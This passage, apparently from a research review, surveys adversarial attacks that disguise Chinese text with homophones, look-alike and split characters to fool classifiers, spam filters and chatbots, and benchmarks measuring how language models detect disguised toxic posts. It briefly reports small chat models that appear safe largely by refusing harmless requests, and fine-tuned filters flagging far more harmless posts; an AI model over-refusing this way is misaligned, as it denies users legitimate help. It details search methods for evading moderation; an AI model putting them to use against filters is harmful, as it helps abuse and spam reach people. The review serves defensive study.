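f_s(x′) − f_s(x).

The number of queries follows from these steps. For a text of n words, m of them important, a search that takes r rounds needs at most

1 + n + 5mr

queries. A text of 50 words takes 51 queries before Argot has changed anything. If ten of the words are important, each round adds up to 50 more, so three rounds bring the total to 201. The same three rounds would take 801 queries if Argot treated all 50 words as important. The real number is often lower, because the last round can stop early and some changes are impossible, such as swapping the characters of a one-character word. Wang and colleagues, who reran Argot on five datasets for their 2024 comparison of attacks, measured an average of 221 queries per text.

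The white-box version replaces the deletions in step 3 with a single gradient calculation. If xᵢⱼ is the jth number in the embedding of word i, the importance of the word is

S(xᵢ) = √( Σⱼ (∂f_y/∂xᵢⱼ)² ).

A large value means a slight change to the word's embedding would strongly affect the model's confidence. One calculation covers every word, which saves about 50 queries on a short review and hundreds on a 1,000-character news article.

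### Results against older classifiers

The first targets were CNNs and LSTMs, two kinds of neural network that researchers widely used before BERT. A CNN detects useful patterns in short runs of words, and an LSTM processes a text in order while keeping a running memory of it. Each came in a character-based and a word-based version. The table shows untargeted attacks on sentiment classification of reviews.

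| Target model | Accuracy before attack | Black-box success | Characters changed | White-box success | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character CNN | 89% | 93.73% | 14% | 99.73% | 10% |
| Word CNN | 90% | 98.31% | 9% | 97.88% | 13% |
| Character LSTM | 90% | 99.73% | 13% | 99.93% | 10% |
| Word LSTM | 90% | 99.05% | 9% | 98.99% | 12% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that white-box attacks succeed more often and need fewer changes, but their figures support this only for the character-based models. Against the word-based models, the white-box attack did slightly worse and changed more of the text, possibly because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny shift in an embedding, while replacing a word is a large jump. Deleting the word may better predict the effect of replacing it.

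In the black-box tests, it took fewer changes to fool the word-based models, as expected if one wrong character can turn a whole word into an unknown one. The gap was wider in targeted attacks on news articles. To make a CNN assign an article to a chosen topic, Argot changed 1% to 14% of the characters when the model was word-based and 10% to 37% when it was character-based. The hardest case was making the character-based CNN classify education articles as sport, which worked 84% of the time with 37% of the characters changed.

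Some successful changes were very small. In a notice about exam results, Argot replaced one 年 (nián, "year") with 碾 (niǎn, "roller"), and the word-based CNN changed the notice's label from education to current affairs. The word "year" does not indicate that a text is about education, so the model evidently relied on cues that a reader would ignore.

Liu and colleagues also tested each of the five changes alone. Sound and look-alike replacements had the highest success rates against every model. Against the character-based CNN, look-alikes alone succeeded 80.1% of the time and sound replacements 70.1%, compared with 93.73% for all five together. Argot also changed fewer characters when it combined all five changes, since it could choose the most damaging option for each word. Sound replacements made up the largest share of the changes in the combined attack, which Liu and colleagues attribute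 to the large number of possible substitutes.

### Results against BERT

The extended study added five BERT-type models, all about 95% accurate on unaltered text. Against these models, Argot's success rate fell to between 76.99% and 81.47%. It succeeded least often against ChineseBERT, which also receives the sound and shape of each character.

Liu and colleagues call the improvement over the older models "quite limited". That is fair for the success rate, but Argot now had to change 32% to 39% of the characters. In a review of 80 characters, the average length in their sentiment data, that is 26 to 31 characters, compared with 7 to 11 for the older models.

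### Can people still read the altered texts?

The evidence for Argot's readability comes from the study with 25 readers and 50 texts. The readers found most of the texts readable and gave them an average of 4.6 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning. Zhang and colleagues published these results in 2020, before anyone had run Argot on BERT, so the 50 texts came from attacks on CNNs and LSTMs. Those attacks changed about 12% of the characters on average. The readers were also about 24 years old, an age group likely to be used to playful spelling online, and they saw each altered text beside the original.

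The attacks on BERT changed more than twice the 15% of characters that Su and colleagues considered harmless to reading, and these results don't show that a text stays readable with a third of its characters changed. An unknown share of the successful attacks may have produced texts that people would also misread.

A 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one that reran Argot, provides better evidence of how much alteration people can cope with. Their program, CMAttack, changed 15% to 18% of the characters, and people then classified both the original and the altered texts.

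| Texts | BERT's accuracy, original → altered | People's accuracy, original → altered | Fluency, original → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping reviews | 93.7% → 34.0% | 95.2% → 94.0% | 4.7 → 4.2 |
| Hotel reviews | 94.5% → 32.3% | 97.0% → 94.6% | 4.8 → 4.0 |
| Spam messages | 97.0% → 63.4% | 98.7% → 96.7% | 4.1 → 3.8 |
| News | 93.4% → 52.2% | 95.0% → 92.8% | 4.5 → 3.9 |

CMAttack's changes lowered people's accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points and BERT's by 34 to 62, so this level of change affects the model much more than it affects readers. But Argot, which made heavier changes, fooled BERT more often.

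Research on English gives another reason for caution. *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints*, a page in the documentation of the TextAttack software library, summarises a re-examination of two well-known synonym attacks. Their changes often failed to preserve meaning, and 38% introduced grammatical errors. Surveys of readers showed that the attacks needed much stricter similarity limits.

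### Fooling a filter without querying it

An attacker may not be able to send hundreds of test messages to a live service. Liu and colleagues therefore tested transfer, which means using texts made without access to the target model. They altered 300 real spam text messages without querying a commercial filter, then submitted them to it, and about 30% passed.

The result is hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues do not report how many of the messages would have passed unaltered. They give one example in which the filter flagged the original message with 100% confidence and accepted the altered version, but one message is not enough to establish a baseline. They also point out that there are about 40 million spam messages a day in China, so even a modest pass rate would let many through.

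### Keeping more than one candidate

Argot's search is greedy. It keeps only the best text from each round, so it can miss a better combination of changes. Suppose a model choosing between two labels is 95% confident in the correct one. Changing word A lowers its confidence to 80%, and changing word B lowers it to 85%, so Argot keeps the change to A. Changing word C as well lowers it to 65%. If changing B and C instead would have lowered it to 40%, flipping the label, Argot has missed an attack that succeeds with two changes.

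Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several of the best texts from each round. If it had kept two, it would have retained both A and B and found the combination of B and C, but each later round would have taken about twice as many queries. *Chinese Adversarial Examples Generation Based on Adaptive Beam Search Algorithm* (Xia and Zhang, 2025) combines beam search with a measure of how much a replacement differs from the original character in structure, sound and shape. The attack strictly limits the amount of change and the loss of meaning. On two tasks, it lowered the accuracy of a CNN, BERT and a network that reads words in sequence by at least 63.84 percentage points.

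### An immune-based search

The team that reran Argot did so to test its own program, ISSC, which changes both the choice of substitutes and the search.

ISSC finds substitutes using an 11-symbol code for each character. The first four symbols describe its sound, including the tone, and the other seven describe its layout, the strokes at its corners and its stroke count. For example, 骛 (wù, "to gallop") has the code 5J04218127C and 鹜 (wù, "duck") has 5J04218127E. The codes differ only in the last symbol, because 骛 has 12 strokes and 鹜 has 14. ISSC compares the sound and shape parts separately and picks words that are close in both. According to Wang and colleagues, Argot would replace 骛 with 凳 (dèng, "stool") for its shape or 物 (wù, "object") for its sound.

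In a weather forecast, three attacks each changed one character of 气象台 (qìxiàngtái, "weather station"). Argot produced 气豚台, whose middle character looks similar to the original but sounds different. *Expanding Scope*'s attack produced 其象台, whose first character sounds similar but looks different. ISSC produced 乞象台, whose first character, 乞 (qǐ, "to beg"), resembles 气 in both ways. All three made the classifier choose the same wrong topic with about the same confidence, so ISSC's advantage is that readers can recognize the original word more easily.

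The search imitates an immune system that produces many antibodies and multiplies the ones that work. It starts with 40 copies of the text, each with one random word replaced, then repeats the following steps up to 30 times:

1. Score all 40 texts.
2. Take the better half and make five copies of each. Most copies receive another random change, and the best of each five survives.
3. Repair the worse half by copying words into them from the best text found so far. Each word has a 50% chance of being copied.
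4. Stop if the best text now fools the model.

The score of a text is

(1 − c) − 0.5ρ,

where c is the model's confidence in the correct label and ρ is the share of the 40 texts that differ from this one by three words or fewer. The second term rewards variety. A text with c = 0.4 that resembles 30 of the 40 scores 0.6 − 0.375 = 0.225. A text with c = 0.5 that resembles only four scores 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, so it ranks higher even though it misleads the model less. This keeps the search from filling up with near-copies of one promising text.

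The table compares the two programs on BERT, using 500 texts per dataset.

| Texts | Argot: success | Argot: changed | ISSC: success | ISSC: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 89.4% | 18.7% | 93.5% | 13.9% |
| Reviews (ChnSentiCorp) | 90.4% | 19.4% | 96.2% | 13.4% |
| Hotel reviews | 96.8% | 9.6% | 97.0% | 7.0% |
| Shopping reviews | 96.2% | 27.1% | 97.1% | 26.7% |
| Sentence pairs | 96.0% | 7.0% | 98.0% | 8.1% |

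Across all the models and datasets, ISSC succeeded 97.3% of the time and changed 12.3% of the characters, compared with 94.7% and 14.9% for Argot. But ISSC needed an average of 3,707 queries per text, about 17 times as many as Argot, and took 60 seconds instead of 7. That is a lot of extra queries and time for an improvement of less than three percentage points on each measure, especially against a service that limits or charges for queries.

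Argot also did much better in this rerun than in its creators' own tests on BERT. On reviews, it changed 19% of the characters and succeeded 90% of the time, compared with the 37% and 81% that Liu and colleagues reported. The datasets and programs were not identical, so the figures don't show which result is more accurate. They suggest that BERT may not be the only reason Argot changed so many characters in the earlier tests.

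Wang and colleagues credit both the code and the search for ISSC's results, but a further test suggests that the search was mainly responsible. They kept the same substitutes and replaced the immune search with either a ranking by deletion, as in Argot, or particle swarm search, which also improves many texts at once.

| Search, with the same substitutes | News: success | News: changed | Reviews: success | Reviews: changed |
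|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion ranking | 87.9% | 22.3% | 88.3% | 23.2% |
| Particle swarm | 87.0% | 18.1% | 89.6% | 17.3% |
| Immune | 93.5% | 13.9% | 96.2% | 13.4% |

With deletion ranking, the sound-shape code made the attack slightly weaker than Argot's own five changes did, though it may produce more readable text.

Targeted attacks were harder for every program. When ISSC tried to make BERT choose one particular news topic, it succeeded about 80% of the time and changed nearly a quarter of the characters. Argot succeeded 63% of the time for one topic and 75% for another, changing 29% to 30% of the characters. Attacks were weaker still when transferred from one model to another. Texts that ISSC had made to fool a smaller relative of BERT lowered BERT's accuracy on reviews from 95.5% to 80.0%, and Argot's lowered it to 86.3%. In a small test on GPT-4, 20 of 100 texts from ISSC and 17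 from Argot succeeded, a difference too small to be meaningful.

Wang and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which adds altered texts to a model's training data. They retrained BERT on shopping reviews with 500 altered texts, about a tenth of the original training set, then attacked it again. Training on ISSC's texts lowered ISSC's success rate from 97% to 61% and Argot's from 96% to 52%. Training on texts from BERT-Attack, which looks for words that fit the context, barely lowered either rate. Even after the most effective training, ISSC still succeeded more than half the time. Wang and colleagues do not report how retraining affected accuracy on unaltered reviews.

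### Chains of association

The attacks described so far replace a word with something directly related to it. Huang and Chen (2024), in *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems*, link several steps together. Their example goes from 幼稚 (yòuzhì) to its English translation, "naive", and then to 拿衣服 (ná yīfu, "take clothes"), which sounds a little like "naive". Someone who knows both languages might recover the original word, but the two Chinese expressions have nothing in common in sound, shape or meaning.

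Huang and Chen store these links in a graph, in which each node is a word or spelling and each edge is one association. There are eight kinds of link, including translation into English, spelling in pinyin, reduction to initials, splitting and look-alikes. The program may change only the most important third of the words. It scores an altered text x′ as

(1 − c) / L,

where c is again the confidence in the correct label and L is the total number of steps between the replacements and the original words.

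Dividing by L favours short chains, but it can also favour a failed attack over a successful one. With two labels, a single-step change that lowers the model's confidence in the correct label to 60% scores 0.4 / 1 = 0.4. A two-step change that lowers it to 30% scores 0.7 / 2 = 0.35. The first text scores higher, although the model still classifies it correctly and misclassifies the second.

The program searches the graph using particle swarm search. It keeps a set of altered texts, called particles, and gives every word in each one its own probability of changing. When a word changes, the program either moves it to a neighbouring node in the graph or copies the corresponding word from the best text found so far. Copying is rare at first and becomes more common, so the particles explore widely at the start and gather around the best text at the end.

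In one example, a review of a delivery service said that the courier was fast and the service good, and thanked him for his hard work. The attack replaced 快 ("fast") with 发思特 (fāsītè), which imitates the English word "fast". It split 好 ("good") into 女子 ("woman") and replaced the first character of 辛苦 (xīnkǔ, "hard work") with 刑 (xíng, "punishment"). The classifier's output changed from positive to negative.

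Huang and Chen compared the attack with two earlier Chinese programs, GreedyAttack and WordChange. The table gives the target's accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. For offensive posts, accuracy is the detection rate.

| Target and texts | Unaltered | GreedyAttack | WordChange | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, takeaway reviews | 93.4% | 54.3% | 52.8% | 32.8% |
| BERT, shopping reviews | 94.4% | 74.8% | 72.4% | 53.2% |
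| BERT, offensive posts | 85.8% | 76.8% | 72.4% | 32.8% |
| First commercial filter, offensive posts | 96.4% | 32.6% | 37.8% | 25.2% |
| Second commercial filter, offensive posts | 89.8% | 45.6% | 49.6% | 36.6% |

The chains made the most difference on BERT and offensive posts. The simpler attacks had already cut the two commercial filters' detection rates by about half or more, which left less for longer chains to reduce.

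Texts altered to fool a local model also misled two chatbots of the time, ERNIE Bot and Tongyi Qianwen. Their accuracy on takeaway reviews fell from 89.2% to 57.7% and from 84.7% to 66.5%, respectively. They still detected 86.4% and 82.7% of the altered offensive posts. Huang and Chen suggest that the rest of an offensive post usually shows that it is offensive. The instructions were also confusing because they asked the chatbots to classify a post's emotion but answer "offensive" or "non-offensive".

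The stronger attack's text was harder for readers to restore. Three annotators tried to restore altered sentences from each program without seeing the originals, a stricter test than Argot's. Huang and Chen measured the results with Word Mover's Distance, which is 0 for identical texts and grows as their words differ more in meaning. The annotators reduced the distance from 0.507 to 0.179 for the chains and from 0.528 to 0.084 for WordChange, which left less than half as much distance as the chains. Huang and Chen consider the loss of readability an acceptable trade for the lower model accuracy. Whether it is acceptable depends on who has to read the message, because a stranger cannot ask the writer what "take clothes" was supposed to mean.

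### Turning the graph into a defence

Huang and Chen tested two defences on the offensive posts, one of which was adversarial training. Replacing just 10% of the offensive training posts with altered versions improved detection of altered posts, and replacing more improved it further. Accuracy on unaltered posts also rose, which surprised Huang and Chen because earlier research had found that making models more robust tends to reduce their accuracy.

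The other defence uses the graph in reverse, replacing each word that is in the graph but not in the model's vocabulary with a connected word that is in the vocabulary. This raised detection of altered posts by 38 to 57 percentage points and changed accuracy on unaltered texts by between −1.3 and +0.3 points.

These gains are probably close to a best case, because the defender used the same graph that had generated the attack, and that graph already contained a path back from every substitute. Adding BERT's gain to its detection rate under attack gives 89.6%, more than the 85.8% it detected in the original posts. This may be because the program sometimes restored a more plainly offensive word than the writer had used. The program also looks only for unknown words. 女子 in the delivery review is an ordinary word, so the program would probably not change it.

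### Better rankings and fewer signals

Some newer attacks keep the word-by-word approach but improve the ranking. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *AdaptiveWordBug* that a single score often picks the wrong words and may fail completely on some texts. Their program combines four scores, one of them independent of the target model, and adjusts their weights for each text. They report that it attacks a Chinese BERT model and ChatGPT more effectively than earlier methods.

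CMAttack ranks words by how the model's confidence changes when a word is hidden and how widely a language model's guesses for the gap vary. Compared with a simpler ranking, this raised the success rate against BERT by 1.8 to 3.5 points and reduced the share of changed characters by about one point or less. ISSC made larger gains by replacing the whole search.

All these rankings assume that the attacker can see the confidence of the target, or at least of a similar model. Many services return only a label. Deleting a word then usually reveals nothing, because the label stays the same whether the confidence falls by one point or forty. In *Efficient hard-label adversarial attacks against natural language processing models*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify two main weaknesses of attacks in this setting: they need many queries and preserve meaning poorly. Their method uses a neural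 network's attention mechanism to build a first altered text, then searches for synonyms that bring it closer to the original meaning.

*PivotAttack* (2026) looks for pivots, which are words that, if left untouched, keep the label the same under almost any change to the other words. It then replaces the pivots with synonyms. To find them within a fixed number of queries, it treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown odds. It spends more of its queries on groups of words that have looked promising so far. Both methods use synonyms, but a ranking obtained this way could equally guide the use of homophones or split characters.

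A language model can also disguise the text without a word-by-word search. *Harder to Defend* (2026) first rewrites abusive Chinese text so that the abuse is implied, then has a rewriting agent apply one of four kinds of disguise, including traditional characters and emoji. The attacker chooses the kind of disguise in advance, and people check that the result is still understandable and harmful. Argot's search does not check this, since its score measures only the target model's confidence.

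## How well do large language models cope?

To test large language models on disguised text, researchers usually alter a whole collection of posts by rule, then ask each model whether each post is offensive. They don't search word by word for changes that fool a particular model, so the results show how often models misread ordinary disguises, and a determined attacker might fool them more often.

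Xiao, Hu and colleagues ran the first such test in *ToxiCloakCN* (2024). They took 4,582 posts about race, gender, sexuality and region, half of them offensive, and replaced 30% of the characters with homophones. In a second version, they used emoji instead. Where possible, they chose harmless posts that also contained swearwords, so that a model could not do well just by spotting swearwords.

The scores are macro F1, which averages one score for offensive posts and one for harmless posts. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that flags everything in a balanced set scores 0.33. With Chinese instructions, GPT-4o scored 0.796 on the original posts, 0.727 with homophones and 0.754 with emoji. Three smaller open models, which the researchers had trained on another set of offensive posts, started lower, at about 0.69, and fell to 0.67 with homophones.

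GPT-4o sometimes labelled a post correctly without understanding it. In one case, it misread a homophone as an abbreviation of "domestic violence", which the post did not mention, but still labelled the post offensive, as the human readers did.

Xiao and colleagues also gave the models the pinyin of each post, since replacing a word with a homophone leaves the pinyin nearly unchanged. With pinyin, GPT-4o's score on homophones rose from 0.727 to 0.741, which contradicts their conclusion that it made every model worse at judging the altered posts. But GPT-4o's score on the original posts fell from 0.796 to 0.763, a larger change than the gain on homophones.

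### Eight kinds of disguise

The homophones in that test could replace any word in a dictionary, whether or not it made the post offensive. Yang and colleagues altered the toxic words themselves, which may be one reason the models they tested lost more performance. They took 2,533 toxic posts from the same source and had GPT-4o-mini mark the toxic words. Human checkers judged the marking correct for 98.6% of posts. The team then altered those words in eight ways and discarded texts that people found hard to read, which left 20,087 altered posts of a possible 20,264.

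The nine models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. The table gives detection rates for four of them with Chinese prompts, next to the readability scores from human annotators.

| Change to the toxic words | Readability (1–5) | GPT-4o | o3-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not rated | 81.29% | 91.78% | 83.05% | 90.63% |
| Traditional characters | 4.5 | 93.68% | 92.08% | 82.35% | 94.86% |
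| Full pinyin | 4.4 | 88.55% | 80.72% | 74.45% | 93.96% |
| Shuffled characters | 3.8 | 79.45% | 76.35% | 63.81% | 89.93% |
| Character splitting | 3.5 | 74.20% | 67.31% | 56.00% | 83.04% |
| Emoji | 3.9 | 73.26% | 70.98% | 59.42% | 90.20% |
| Similar shape | 3.7 | 66.51% | 67.68% | 59.59% | 85.86% |
| Pinyin abbreviation | 3.5 | 55.73% | 57.09% | 41.68% | 79.11% |
| Homophone | 4.2 | 48.99% | 48.56% | 38.95% | 68.10% |

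The changes that are hardest for people to read are not always the hardest for models to detect. Eight of the nine models had their lowest detection rate on homophones, although people found these easier to read than every other change except traditional characters and full pinyin. People found split characters and abbreviations equally hard to read, but GPT-4o's detection rate was 18 percentage points higher for split characters.

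The order makes more sense in terms of what each change leaves for a model to work with. Full pinyin gives the pronunciation directly. A homophone seems to require an extra step, because in the idiom tests by Yue and colleagues, models could identify how characters are pronounced but often failed to recover a word from its homophones. An abbreviation clearly stands for something, but contains too little information to identify the word. A homophone is an ordinary character with the wrong meaning, and nothing marks it as a substitute. A model that misses the substitution may judge only the rest of the sentence. For example, GPT-4o interpreted a post as praise when it began with a look-alike version of an insult and then said, sarcastically, that the man spoke very convincingly.

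Oddly, GPT-4o detected more toxic posts after some changes, such as conversion from simplified to traditional characters, which adds no information about the meaning. Yang and colleagues suggest that such changes make a model more sensitive to harmful content. If so, the model may be reacting to the unusual writing itself, in which case it would also flag more harmless posts. They altered only the toxic posts, so this cannot be tested with their data.

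Only two of the nine models, GPT-4o and Qwen-turbo, detected more posts in full pinyin than in the original, and only with Chinese prompts. With an English translation of the same prompt, GPT-4o's detection rate was 77.34% on the originals, 61.78% on full pinyin and 20.89% on homophones.

Yang and colleagues write that detection rates for homophones and abbreviations were consistently below 60%, but with Chinese prompts this holds for only seven of the nine models. Qwen-turbo detected 68.10% of the homophones and 79.11% of the abbreviations, and Yi-1.5-9B detected 60.65% and 69.16%. Chinese companies developed both models, but a Chinese company also developed DeepSeek-V3, which had the lowest detection rates of the nine for both homophones and abbreviations.

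### How much the prompt matters

The main prompt defined toxic content and showed the answer format. Yang and colleagues also tried a shorter prompt without the definition and a longer one with eight example sentences. The table shows how often three models detected posts with homophones when given the Chinese version of each prompt.

| Model | Main prompt | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
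| GPT-4o-mini | 44.20% | 33.19% | 18.20% |
| Qwen-turbo | 68.10% | 25.99% | 36.50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.49% | 53.01% | 31.00% |

Changing the prompt could matter more than changing the model. Qwen-turbo did better than Qwen2.5-7B on all eight kinds of disguise with the long main prompt, but worse on all eight with the short one. The long prompt may have lowered detection because its examples are all in plain Chinese, which could lead a model to expect insults in plain words.

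Yang and colleagues take the higher rates as support for their main prompt. But a prompt can raise the detection rate by making a model flag more text overall, and they do not report false alarms for the alternative prompts. Qwen-turbo's lead is therefore weak evidence of how well it reads disguised text.

### Catching more by flagging more

The danger of relying on the detection rate is clearest in the attempts to improve GPT-4o-mini. Yang and colleagues first added ten examples of each kind of disguise, with explanations, to the prompt. They then fine-tuned the model, changing its parameters through further training, with 10, 20 or 40 examples. Finally, they wrote a prompt that told the model to look for signs of toxicity and restore any disguised words before judging the post. The last column gives the share of harmless posts the model wrongly flagged.

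| Method | Splitting detected | Abbreviations detected | Emoji detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 59.01% | 50.53% | 73.49% | 2.71% |
| Examples in the prompt | 87.13% | 92.46% | 88.36% | 3.99% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples | 98.13% | 98.64% | 95.07% | 30.59% |
| Fine-tuning on 20 examples | 97.90% | 98.81% | 97.03% | 32.80% |
| Fine-tuning on 40 examples | 99.40% | 99.24% | 96.67% | 31.33% |
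| Three-step prompt | 97.34% | 93.64% | 93.85% | 3.15% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples nearly doubled the detection of abbreviations but also multiplied false alarms by eleven, which Yang and colleagues call overcorrection. In one false alarm, the model flagged a post whose writer admired someone for running five kilometres a day and joked, partly in emoji, that their own legs would break.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts are toxic and disguised with abbreviations. The original model would catch about 51 of them and wrongly flag about 268 of the 9,900 harmless posts. The model trained on ten examples would catch about 99 and wrongly flag about 3,028, or about 57 more false alarms for each additional toxic post caught. A real service might see fewer false alarms, because the harmless posts in this test come from discussions of contentious topics and are probably harder to judge than everyday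 messages.

The researchers do not report how many of the training examples were harmless. If most were toxic, the model may have learned to answer "toxic" more often, and a balanced set might have avoided much of the damage. The model was also trained on only ten to forty examples, so the result suggests that quick fixes are risky but does not rule out training on a larger scale.

Native speakers checked the models' answers to see whether the models had correctly interpreted the text they flagged. The misinterpretation rate is the share of checked answers in which the model misread the disguised wording, even if its label was right.

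| Method, with GPT-4o-mini | Splitting misread | Abbreviations misread | Emoji misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 73.33% | 60.00% | 30.00% |
| Fine-tuning | 74.07% | 62.96% | 42.86% |
| Three-step prompt | 47.82% | 39.13% | 12.90% |

The fine-tuned models detected about 98% to 99% of split posts, but their misinterpretation rate for these posts was about three quarters. The misinterpretation rates look like fractions of about 30 answers or fewer (74.07% is 20 out of 27), so differences of a few points are not meaningful. No such rate is given for the model without help, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning made the model worse at reading the posts or only made it flag posts more often.

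A filter can catch an abusive post without understanding it, for example by treating split characters as a sign of abuse. A model that has learned to do this will also flag a joke or a nickname written with split characters. The low false-alarm rates for the two prompting methods do not rule this out, because the harmless posts had not been altered in the same way.

The three-step prompt gave the best balance, with detection above 93% and few additional false alarms. It described the kinds of disguise used in the test, so it might do less well on kinds it did not describe.

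Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CSSBench*, found a similar trade-off in ten small chat models. Several seemed safe against disguised harmful requests mainly because they also refused many harmless ones.

### Key words and their surroundings

In SinoGlyphBench, published in September 2026, Wang and colleagues altered both harmful and harmless posts. They also separated the words that decide a post's label from the words around them. For example, the writer of one harmless post asks to be left out of a remark and adds "I do not dislike people from Northeast China". The quoted statement contains the deciding words, and the rest of the post is background.

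The test uses 980 posts from three earlier collections, including one of posts that users had already disguised by sound. Models labelled each post as hostile towards a group, abusive in some other way, harmless, or too unclear to judge without context. The researchers changed the key words, the background or both, by splitting characters or replacing components with look-alike symbols from other scripts. They then compared each model's answer for the altered post with its answer for the original under the same conditions.

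The 12 models date from 2025 and 2026 and include GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Over 176,916 comparisons, 75.7% of the decisions that were correct on the original posts stayed correct. The share of harmful posts the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of harmless or unclear posts they labelled harmful rose by 4.7 points.

The models also labelled fewer harmless posts correctly after the changes, 78.3% compared with 89.4% before. About half of the drop came from posts they now called harmful. They labelled most of the rest "unclear", which might send a post to a human moderator if the service has one.

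| Part of the post changed | Fall in accuracy | Correct decisions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 2.1 points | 81.6% |
| Key words only | 4.4 points | 77.3% |
| Both | 8.5 points | 68.3% |

Changing the key words did more damage than changing the background. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the number of characters changed, so the position of the changes matters as well as their number. When they changed both parts, the share of harmful posts that were missed rose by 12.5 percentage points.

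The models lost 18.4% of their correct decisions when only the background words changed, not far below the 22.7% they lost when only the key words changed. The background result is harder to explain, though some of the loss may be reasonable because the surrounding words can show whether a writer is making an insult or quoting one.

But the figures also suggest a good deal of plain instability. Before the changes, the models were right about 50% of the time, as the results for the four labels imply. Losing 18.4% of those decisions should therefore have lowered accuracy by about nine points, yet it fell by only two. The missing seven points are decisions that went the other way, from wrong to right. The same calculation gives about seven points for changes to the key words and for changes to both parts:

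| Part changed | Right to wrong, per 100 decisions | Wrong to right, per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 9 | 7 |
| Key words only | 11 | 7 |
| Both | 16 | 7 |

Disguising a post is unlikely to make it easier to understand, so most of the seven were probably close calls that any small change could have reversed. A similar number may have changed in the other direction for the same reason. If so, the 24.3% of correct decisions lost overall overstates the effect of the disguise, and the five-point fall in accuracy is closer to the true effect. Wang and colleagues could test this by making trivial changes to the posts, such as adding a full stop, and counting how many answers change.

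The posts were hard to label. Two people labelled all 980 independently, and their agreement was 0.333 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then reviewed the posts and settled the differences. Comparing each answer with the same model's answer to the original reduces the effect of doubtful labels but does not remove it, because an answer counts as correct only if it matches the final label.

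Close calls cannot be the full explanation, however, because some models hardly changed their answers. The next table covers a smaller set of 157 posts with equal room for changes in the key words and the background. It shows the results when the researchers changed both parts and gave the models the text without a warning.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Correct decisions kept, splitting | Correct decisions kept, other scripts |
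|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67.2% | 98.1% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.9% | 95.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 69.4% | 88.2% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.7% | 85.6% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.0% | 83.0% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.6% | 63.3% | 62.8% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 66.2% | 51.9% | 43.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro judged roughly 105 of the original posts correctly and got about two of those wrong once the characters were split. A general-purpose model can therefore cope with split characters almost perfectly. Gemini was no more accurate than most of the other models on the original posts, so its advantage is in reading altered text, not in judging harm. With only 157 posts, differences of a few points between the other models could be due to chance.

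### Foreign symbols, pictures and warnings

Symbols from other scripts are encoded as different tokens from the Chinese components they resemble. In text, the models found these symbols harder than ordinary splits, so Wang and colleagues also showed the posts as pictures to the ten models that accept images. Some runs included a warning that the writing might be deliberately disguised. The figures are averages over the three ways of placing the changes.

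| Input | Warning | Correct decisions kept, splitting | Correct decisions kept, other scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | No | 83.6% | 76.2% |
| Text | Yes | 84.6% | 77.6% |
| Picture | No | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| Picture | Yes | 79.6% | 81.7% |

Pictures helped with foreign symbols, as expected if the trouble lies in the tokens rather than the shapes, but they made ordinary splits harder. A picture shows the parts side by side, so the model still has to join them into one character, and it may also misread the picture. The two text-only models, both from DeepSeek, do not explain the difference between picture and text results. Without them, the text averages without a warning would be about 82.6% and 76.1%.

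The choice of font could also matter. In a test on two Intern models, with the warning and with foreign symbols throughout the post, switching to a serif font reduced the share of correct decisions kept from 76.5% to 63.3%. The same switch helped in some other combinations.

The warning added only 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points on average. It helped most with heavily altered text, where it raised the average for foreign symbols from 66.7% to 70.8%. With the warning, the share of correct decisions that GPT-5.5 kept rose from 66.7% to 76.8% when foreign symbols appeared throughout the post, but fell from 93.8% to 82.9% when only the key words were split.

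In the test on the two Intern models, a warning alone worked better than a warning with examples of altered characters. When characters were split throughout the text, the models kept 67.0% of their correct decisions without help, 78.0% with the warning and 72.4% with the warning and examples.

The human annotators correctly identified 99.13% of the altered characters out of context, including all of those with foreign symbols and 99.08% of the split ones. These percentages imply that only about 30 of the 572 forms they saw used foreign symbols, so the perfect score is based on few cases.

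This also does not show how well people would do on the models' task, because the annotators knew that each form stood for a single character. A reader of a full post has to work out where each altered character begins and ends. Nobody measured how often people change their decision about a post once its characters are split. They might have changed some of their decisions too, given how much the labellers disagreed about the original posts.

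### Newer models and everyday slang

In toxicity tests, a model can understand a post perfectly and still disagree with the reference label. Tests of internet slang avoid this problem. In *CNeo-Bench*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to define 4,759 new Chinese expressions, after removing harmful content. The models also had to write the original form of homophones and split characters, and were given an example sentence for each homophone.

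The table shows three of the stronger models, released in late 2025 and early 2026. All the models answered without writing out their reasoning first.

| Model | Abbreviations defined | Homophones defined | Split forms defined | Homophones restored | Split forms restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.40% | 48.81% | 21.74% | 56.76% | 22.73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.85% | 60.21% | 69.57% | 64.46% | 54.55% |
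| Kimi-K2.5 | 76.56% | 70.82% | 82.61% | 68.17% | 59.09% |

The two Chinese models did much better than GPT-5.1, whereas Chinese models had no clear advantage in the toxicity test by Yang and colleagues. The expressions here are established slang, so a model trained on more Chinese social media may have learned many of them already, which wouldn't help it with newly invented disguises. The results for split forms are also uncertain, because the collection contains only 23 of them.

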